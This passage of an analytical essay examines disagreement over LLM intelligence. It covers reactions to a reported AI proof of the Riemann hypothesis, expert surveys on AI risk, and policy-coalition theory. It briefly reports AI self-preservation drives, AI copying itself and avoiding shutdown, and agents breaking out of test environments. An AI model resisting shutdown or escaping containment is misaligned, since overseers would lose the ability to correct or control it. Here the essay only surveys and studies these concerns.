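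The proof is a weaker challenge to the claim about meaning. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's century-old definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. This definition refers to nothing outside the symbols, so Bender and Koller could accept the result and still deny that Claude knows what a prime number is.

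Bender might answer differently, but a news search found no response from her to the proof. Her interview with KIRO 7 took place the day before the announcement. It is unclear whether Gebru or Hanna has commented.

The nearest thing to a response from AI ethics came from mathematicians. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accuses AI companies of holding "an impoverished view of intelligence and human achievement" and asks for democratic oversight of them. It complains that no person understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, much as Bender and colleagues asked who answers for the truth of a chatbot's output. But it describes the systems as "autonomous computer programs that investigate deep mathematical questions" rather than as parrots, and fears them as instruments of power. Like Chu, the association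 is alarmed because it thinks the ability is real.

The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". If it meant certainty beyond any possible doubt, few long proofs by humans meet that standard either. If it meant certainty in the ordinary sense, the objection was valid for only a day.

### Who did the work

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but said people were misreading it. He argued that a brilliant mathematician had guided the whole process "over a period of months" and that current AI could not have produced the proof alone.

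Alpöge gave Claude plenty of guidance, including the choice of approach and the simplified setting. The timeline in the announcement runs only from 6 October to 16 November, though he had been doing other mathematics with Claude for longer. But he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had little mastery of one of the fields the later steps belong to, so he is very unlikely to have dictated those steps.

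Some of what he brought to the work came from another AI system. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline begins with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the company released 722 manuscripts that day, each presenting a solution, found with AI, to a well-known open problem.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September, is harder to attribute to human guidance. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can give infinite speeds, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Nobody could have directed each step, because if all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent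 running day and night.

However, people may have supplied the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the human contribution came before the agents started. The case is too disputed to show whether AI can produce such a proof without human ideas.

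Marcus is therefore right to correct people who think Alpöge typed in a request and waited. He concludes that AGI has not arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed the mathematician. That follows if AGI means a system that can do such work alone, but it leaves largely open whether Claude is intelligent in a weaker sense. Doctoral students often work on a problem their supervisor chose, using an approach the supervisor suggested. A student who then finds steps the supervisor couldn't have found gets a good deal of credit.

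### Deep Blue or Move 37

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of "brute force in a special-purpose way" that didn't generalise to much else. He stresses that the proof relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine has no equivalent of Mathlib. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract.

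The comparison fits Lean better than Claude, since LLMs of the same general kind also write software, translate and draft contracts, well or badly. The remaining objection is that skill in a field where a program can check every answer may not carry over to fields where no program can. This is Marcus's best point, and it fits the evidence from METR, Epoch AI and Narayanan's team. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

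Yudkowsky's warning about testable tasks rests on nearly the same premise as Marcus's argument. They disagree about how much of the world such tasks cover and how much the rest matters. Marcus is thinking of biology, business and robotics, where checking is slow or imprecise. Häggström thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and notes that software engineering and cybersecurity have advanced just as dramatically in the past year. An AI that is poor at contracts could still help build a better AI, and Marcus's argument, which is mostly about profits, doesn't rule this out.

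The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Experts first suspected that the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, but they later admired it. Go players learned from AlphaGo's play, while few people thought they had learned much about chess from Deep Blue's calculations.

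Marcus wrote that he had not yet heard of any new techniques in the proof. The announcement had described at least one possible new technique, the chain of √*X* theta lifts, but the few people qualified to judge it have had only two weeks to do so. Yates's comparison will look right if mathematicians start using the idea on other problems; otherwise, Marcus's will look better.

Marcus also cited the proof's length, "250,000 pages (hardly elegant)". He had taken the number from Alpöge, who admitted the next day that it was a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's explanation, "I find big number extremely hilarious".

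On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and would fill roughly 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. A separate attempt by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, made without Anthropic's help, runs to 940 pages and by his own account is far from ready. The length of Claude's first version therefore mostly reflected haste, and is poor evidence that Claude found the proof by brute force.

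### Whether anyone has to understand a proof

A deeper objection is that the result isn't really a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, start with the proofs in journals and textbooks, which use ordinary language, leave gaps and often contain small mistakes. Other mathematicians still accept them because they can understand and test the ideas. In principle, a reader can check a proof without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians also assumed that they could expand a good proof into a complete formal one if necessary.

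AI has now produced formal proofs without readable versions. De Toffoli and Duede respond that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. What Alpöge released is not a proof by this definition.

The point about checking alone was strong on 20 November. Someone reading a line a minute for eight hours a day would have needed about 97 years to get through 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker took under 28 minutes, but the reader then has to trust the checker. At the same reading rate, the 76,000-line version would take 158 days. A line a minute is optimistic for such dense code, but one persistent person could at least finish checking it.

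A mathematician could follow every line of the proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and nobody has yet published an explanation that shows why. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, that is meant to present the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them.

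Mathematicians have argued about this before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the whole argument, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem anyway, though many still wish it had a nicer proof.

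Aaronson expects something similar here, writing that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. He agrees with De Toffoli and Duede on this, although he made the parrot joke and they called the triumph empty. If all three stopped using the word "proof", as in Chalmers's test, they could agree that the hypothesis is true, that computers have checked every step, and that people don't yet know why it holds. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what mathematicians should admire and reward.

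Some people's careers depend on that argument. The Association for Human Mathematics says the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the machine's proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes mathematicians as used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and argues that AI is changing this. Astronomers don't dismiss an observation because nobody can explain it yet, but they don't consider their work finished either.

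"Empty" is still too strong. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now remove that condition. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised hypothesis is true. We now know that it is, so Miller's test is reliable even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis holds.

The objection also has little bearing on whether Claude is intelligent, because it concerns a lack of human understanding. Claude's own explanation of the proof is more relevant, and it was bad. According to Alpöge, the first theorem in the write-up began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½, which no competent mathematician would think a reader needed to be told. Claude found a new route to the Riemann hypothesis but badly misjudged its audience, so it has some of the abilities we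 expect from a mathematician and lacks others.

### What people said before and after

On 26 November a fellow researcher told Häggström that no AI has come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis because AI is incapable of real creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that a problem takes years to become prestigious, while the best models have been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year. So no AI could have met the standard yet, however creative it was.

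The reply about prestige is convincing, but the charge of moving the goalposts needs evidence that Häggström doesn't give. He doesn't report his colleague ever having said that proving the hypothesis would count as creative. The general worry also dates back to at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Only the particular test, posing a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis, seems to have appeared after the proof.

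Marcus's record is easier to check because he writes so much. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In his post about the proof, Marcus mentions his successful prediction from that year but not the rebuke.

The objection about understanding also predates the Riemann proof. In July, an AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) carried a photo caption about how much the solution was worth if nobody could understand it.

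| Objection | Before or after the proof? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is misleading to suggest that AI could prove the hypothesis | Before: Marcus, September 2024 | Refuted |
| AI gains most where answers are easy to verify | Before: Marcus, 2024 | Holds |
| A proof that people can't follow is worth little | Before: Tymoczko and others since the 1970s | Partly holds |
| A person guided the work | After | True, but Claude supplied important steps |
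| The proof is 250,000 pages long | After | False |
| The problem was easier than people thought | After | Possible |
| AI has never posed a question of this rank | After, in this form | Untestable for years |

An objection isn't worse just because it was raised after the proof. Nobody could have known how much Alpöge contributed until he described it. The objection that the problem was easier than expected is also partly reasonable, since any solved problem turns out to have been solvable. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, conceded it and replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might also be "easier than expected" to find.

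Some realists had also stated their views before the proof. In September 2025 an audience member at a Swedish university asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would prove the hypothesis, and he bet on AI if it happened soon. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later helped to check the proof, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. Yudkowsky says that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. AI companies try many problems and advertise the ones they solve, so success on a problem that outsiders had picked is much better evidence.

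In these statements, no one said what a failure would have shown. There had been one that summer. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August that Claude had made progress on a related problem but none on the hypothesis itself. The failure was hardly a surprise, since even days before the proof, the central forecast on Metaculus was for a solution in 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

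A failure carries very little information when almost nobody expects a success. Suppose a realist would have put the chance of an AI proof in 2026 at 1%, and a sceptic at 0.1%. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right about AI should become 91% confident in the realist's view after a success, but drop only to 49.8% after a failure. Thirty years of such failures would lower that confidence only to 43%. Realists can therefore fairly claim more support from this proof than they would have lost without it. But a realist who said the odds were rising steeply every year would have lost more support over a long wait, and should have acknowledged that.

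Some people on the realist side have probably overreacted. Within about a week of the announcement, the odds on prediction markets that someone will resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. The forecast does have a deadline, though, and anyone who bet on a resolution at the new price will lose money if the problem is still open at the start of 2028.

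## What surveys and structured debates have found

Most people who argue about LLMs in public hold strong views, so they are a poor guide to which views go together among everyone else. If belief in the intelligence of LLMs divides people into camps, whether someone thinks LLMs understand should help predict their views on extinction, electricity use and regulation. Researchers have collected some relevant answers, but they have seldom asked the questions that would test this directly.

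### An even split in 2022

The most direct evidence is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that LLMs came from. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), reports results for 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

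Respondents had to say whether "some generative model trained only on text" could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", if it had "enough data and computational resources". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed with this claim, which Bender and Koller had denied two years earlier. But the statement was about what some model could do, so a person could agree and still think that the models of 2022 understood nothing. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also trained on other data, such as images, so some of the doubters probably thought that a model needed grounding to understand language.

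Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. This invites what Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. Two people with identical expectations of future models could have given opposite answers, and the 51% figure doesn't show how often that happened.

Only 36% thought that text-based benchmarks could, even in principle, measure a model's understanding of language. So at least roughly 15% of respondents thought a text-trained model could understand language but did not think such tests could measure it. Bender's distrust of benchmarks was evidently common among people who rejected her conclusion.

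The answers were moderately correlated. Respondents who believed that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent work as a significant step towards AGI, which the survey also left undefined. The correlation was 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, so one answer accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in the other (0.42 squared). They were also less likely to think that the field focused too much on scale, with a correlation of −0.35.

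The link with ethics was weaker. Worry about the carbon footprint of large models had a correlation of only −0.28 with belief in machine understanding, for models trained on more than text. It correlated more strongly with the views that the field focused too much on scale (0.38) and that private firms had too much influence (0.35). "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" combines the same concerns.

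Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of answers that varied together. The largest, which they named "scaling maximalism", combined the belief that language models can understand language with little concern about carbon emissions, but it explained only 11.7% of the variation in the data. The second, which explained 5.5%, is more surprising because it links the concerns of ethics critics and safety researchers, who often treat each other as rivals. In 2022, people who considered AGI an important concern also tended, weakly, to worry about carbon emissions and to think it unethical to release systems that are easy to misuse.

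Doubts about understanding didn't rule out fear of catastrophe either. Women were less likely than men to think that a text-only model could understand language (37% against 58%). Yet 46% of women, against 36% of all respondents, thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. These are group averages, so they don't show that the same women gave both answers, but the two views are compatible, because a system could make a disastrous decision precisely because it understands nothing.

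The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified, and many heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of them but only about 35% of the field's main professional association. 61% of Americans thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, and Americans and non-Americans had each answered as they did, agreement would have been about 45%. The disagreement was real, but the even split partly reflects who replied.

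### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a later survey about the danger and control of AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied (about 10%). The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The table gives average ratings for five of them.

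| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

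Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overblown. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop drives of its own and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those with the tool view also wanted AGI sooner.

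That last finding fits Andreessen but not the ethics critics. Gebru also wants AI systems to be tools, but doesn't want AGI at all. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk today was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil machine. People can hold the tool view because they think AI is too weak to escape control or that good engineering will control even a very strong system. Field's questions mostly don't distinguish these two reasons.

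The averages also suggest that "tool" and "agent" are slightly misleading names. Safety researchers and academics disagreed mostly about whether people could cope with a system that had self-preservation drives, and much less about whether those drives will emerge. They were only 0.36 points apart on whether the drives will emerge, with both leaning towards yes, but 1.64 points apart on the off switch and 1.70 on whether people overstate the risks.

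These results rest on very few safety researchers, probably about seven, because each of their nine averages is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7). With seven respondents, changing one rating of the statement about existing methods from 5 to 1 would have lowered the average from 3.57 to 3.00, the neutral point. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project. The results from such a small, connected group can't show whether their views are typical of the profession.

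Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the resource-gathering and self-protection in Häggström's argument. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a worry silly seldom read about it. Field's own experiment is evidence against this explanation. Participants' ratings of the statements hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, but this doesn't show what a month of reading would do.

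Respondents agreed more than the clusters suggest. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' concern.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the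 typical worried participant 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves, for example, fewer than a million people alive for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with even the worried group's small shift. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

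Neither misunderstanding nor disagreement about future capabilities explained this gap well. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments accurately, and both expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI able to outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. These sceptics were capability realists, at least about the future, but they still thought the risk was about 170 times smaller than the worried group did.

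Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. In their example, a worried participant starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. One of the best real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were not strong cruxes.

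The groups disagreed partly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

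The study looked closely at 22 people and was not a survey. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped choose the worried group. The sceptics did not include people like Bender or Gebru, who doubt the premise to which the sceptics gave a 90% probability. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. Some agents have since broken out of their test environments, so questioning the same 22 people again would be a good test of whether such demonstrations do change the sceptics' minds.

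### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, got a similar answer without bringing anyone together. Their analysis, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026, covers 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast since 2018. They used language models to break guests' arguments about AI into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. The software then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and searched for the premises on which each pair first disagreed.

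LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually, with each person's own AI assistant blocking manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that the first failure could leave no chance to try again.

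The table compares how often guests used each kind of premise with how often it was a root of their disagreement. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting those for the other four kinds.

| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
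| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The last row appears to count against the deflationary view, since hardly any of the argument about extinction seems to be about words. But the method makes verbal disputes hard to find, because before comparing premises, the software discarded every pair whose conclusions one person could consistently hold, which is where merely verbal disputes would show up. This step removed only 18% of the pairs on extinction, so it can't change that result much, but it removed 63% of the pairs on jobs and 74% on AI companions.

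Values and definitions seemed to matter more on the topic of AI companions than on other topics, though the sample for this topic was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that talking to a machine can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the right benefit to measure.

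Anyone who thinks that LLMs don't understand arguments has reason to distrust a study in which DeepSeek and Claude analysed the arguments and GPT-4.1 made the final decisions. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The software also had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, and speakers left values unstated more often than anything else. If the software guessed those values wrongly, it could have missed conflicts over them. Rosenberg's team, working with live participants who could explain themselves, also found that forecasts and ideas about how the world works divided people most, which is some reassurance.

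### The same present, a different future

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its employees' expectations of AI with the public's. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Those questions asked when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making the Nobel-level discovery.

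The surveys reached 10,980 adults, drawn from an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 employees. Between 12% and 21% of the adults, depending on the question, answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option but could skip questions.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So staff and the public seem to agree about what AI would do to jobs but disagree about how good it will get. The company's researchers attribute the gap to different experience of AI. Staff use the newest models every day, and 59% of them said a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use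 AI at work.

Experience may well raise employees' expectations of AI, but people who already expected a great deal from it were also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and many employees stand to gain if the company does well. One survey can't separate these explanations. Following new employees from their first day would help, because selection would make their expectations high from the start, while experience should raise them over time.

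PyTorchKR reports that when the polling firm repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof between the two polls, which might explain some of the rise, but the second poll also asked different people.

### The critics these studies missed

None of these five studies picked out AI ethics critics as a group. Field sorted people by job, Rosenberg's team sorted them by how likely they thought catastrophe was, and Anthropic sorted them by employer. The podcast study sorted conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic. Those categories fit Yampolskiy but not Bender, who is pessimistic about what AI companies will do but dismissive of their machines' abilities. None of the five studies asked people both whether today's LLMs understand or are intelligent and which AI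 policies they support.

The idea that believing large language models are intelligent divides people into political camps comes mainly from watching prominent people argue. The strongest statistical evidence for it is a set of moderate correlations found among language researchers in 2022, when they were asked about models that did not yet exist.

A better study would define usefulness, test performance, general ability, understanding and consciousness, and ask about each separately when asking what LLMs have or can do. It would also ask people which policies they want and whose judgement they trust, then repeat the questions with the same people a year later. If beliefs about LLMs shape people's other views, those who change their minds about LLMs should later change which policies they want. If group loyalty shapes beliefs about LLMs, people should change their minds about LLMs after they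 change friends or employers.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a hint of the second pattern. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that people would assume their peers had learned something new, but they couldn't rule out that people go along with those they respect.

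## Whether the belief is a deep commitment

In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, two American scholars of public policy, developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain why opponents so rarely persuade each other in disputes that go on for decades despite plenty of scientific evidence. The framework gives a fairly precise meaning to the suspicion that people hold "LLMs are intelligent", or its denial, more as a creed than as a finding.

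### Three layers of belief

The framework divides politics into policy subsystems. Each consists of a topic, a territory and everyone who tries to influence policy on that topic there, including scientists, journalists, officials and lobbyists. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) reports that a subsystem usually contains one to five advocacy coalitions, groups of people who share important beliefs and coordinate what they do. Nobody has time to assess all the evidence, so people filter it through the beliefs they already hold.

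Those beliefs come in three layers. The glossary entry *deep core beliefs* quotes the political scientist Karin Ingold, who describes the deepest layer as "fundamental normative and ontological axioms", meaning basic views about what is good and what exists. It also quotes Paul Cairney, who compares a change at this level to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs apply to a single subject. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) includes among them beliefs about how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details. The table illustrates the three layers.

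| Layer | Wolves in Sweden | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Whether wild nature has value apart from its use to people | Whether a machine could have a mind; whether large companies deserve trust |
| Policy core | Whether wolves are under threat, and whether hunting or inbreeding is the main cause | Whether LLMs are capable enough to cause a catastrophe or replace workers |
| Secondary | How many wolves hunters may shoot in one county this year | How much computing power should oblige a company to report a training run |

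Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that people protect their deeper layers of belief by conceding shallower ones. A coalition will abandon a detail before it admits a weakness in its policy core, and the line-up of allies and opponents should stay much the same for a decade or so. Opponents learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because with too little they don't pay attention and with too much they only defend themselves. They also learn more if they meet in a prestigious forum with professional norms, and if the subject allows measurement and experiment.

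AI meets some of these conditions. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model thousands of times. But Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected more learning about natural systems partly because rivers and forests don't act strategically. The companies that build LLMs can act strategically, because they know which tests people watch and can train their models for them. Critics and realists also seldom meet in a forum that both respect, though Bender and Bubeck's stage debate was an exception.

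Tests of the framework have had mixed results. Weible and Nohrstedt cite some studies that found stable coalitions and others that found members defecting. They also cite a study of Danish pharmacy policy in which opponents learned from each other about policy core matters, which should be rare under the framework. Dowding, in a chapter also titled *The advocacy coalition framework*, is harsher, arguing that most of the hypotheses are fairly trivial and that researchers have confirmed few of them. The framework is probably more useful for sorting beliefs than for predicting what will happen to them.

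It may also be too early to apply it to AI. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, call a subsystem "nascent" if the issue is new, few or no policies deal with it, and it isn't clear which level of government is responsible. They expect people's beliefs to be fluid and inconsistent at this stage and to become more coherent with time. AI is partly past this stage, since the European Union has an AI Act, but the United States is still fighting over whether states may regulate it. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet check whether the camps that formed around it will last a decade. Marcus is one of the few people whose record is long enough to check, since he has been making much the same complaint about neural networks since 2001.

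### Where the claim belongs

Capability realism looks like a policy core belief because it concerns how serious a problem AI is and doesn't shape people's views on other policy areas, such as fisheries. But it has ties to deep core beliefs. A functionalist will find it easier to accept than someone who thinks that only living things can think. Bender's moral objection to comparing people with chatbots is about human uniqueness. Distrust of corporate power is another such belief, since it applies to oil and medicine as well as to software. These ties could make a belief about LLMs hard to change even if it isn't very deep itself.

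The claims within "genuinely intelligent" also differ in how deep a commitment they involve. Claims about test scores are close to plain facts, claims about general ability belong to the policy core, and claims about understanding depend more on what a person thinks minds are. If the framework is right, critics should concede test scores first, general ability later and understanding last, which is roughly what has happened. Salvaggio grants that LLMs can code, and Marcus admires the Riemann proof but denies that AGI has arrived. However, this order doesn't show that anyone is protecting a deep commitment. A completely open-minded sceptic would make concessions in the same order, because a test score is direct evidence about performance and only indirect evidence about minds.

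There is also some doubt about whether this belief holds coalitions together, as a policy core belief should. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* applied the framework to the Biden years and identified two coalitions, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls. If that grouping is right, people chose their allies by how much regulation they wanted, regardless of whether they thought language models were intelligent.

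Holding a belief for a long time doesn't prove that it is a deep commitment either. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, found no compelling evidence that stable opinions are substantially more principled than unstable ones, although scholars have long assumed that stable opinions rest on deeper values. The study used two panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, with more than 22,000 respondents in all. Someone may keep the same view of LLMs for years only because their friends share it, or because they once defended it in public.

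### The devil shift

In 1987 Sabatier and two colleagues coined the term "devil shift" for people's tendency to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. People remember losses better than wins, so the other side seems to win all the time. They also find it hard to think well of their own side without thinking badly of the other.

Nilsson and colleagues studied one part of the devil shift, the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power, among members of Sweden's regional wildlife committees between 2013 and 2017. They compared how powerful each side thought it was with how powerful its opponents thought it was, grouping people first by shared beliefs and then by the interest group they identified with. The devil shift was stronger between sides grouped by belief than between sides grouped by identity, and serving on committees together didn't reduce it over time.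 *Dealing with bad guys*, which covers nine Swiss policy disputes, found more evidence that people exaggerate their opponents' malice than that they exaggerate their opponents' power.

Many claims in the AI debate may misrepresent opponents. Andreessen accuses people who would slow AI of wanting more suffering, and Gebru interprets talk of extinction as a disguised bid for power. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argued that people working on near-term and long-term risks often exaggerate their differences. But that paper reviewed possible sources of disagreement and didn't measure what the two groups thought of each other. A Swedish-style survey would ask safety researchers how much influence they have, then ask critics how much influence those researchers have. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell a distortion from a fair description, since AI companies do have vast wealth and easy access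 to governments.

### Why evidence may fail to persuade

There are several rival explanations for why people keep their view of LLMs after new results, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Supporting assumptions absorb the bad news | After each surprise, people keep the main belief and change a lesser one |
| The belief rests on something people never question | Fair-minded, well-informed people can't agree on what would count as evidence |
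| People protect their standing in a group | The most knowledgeable members of opposing groups are the furthest apart |
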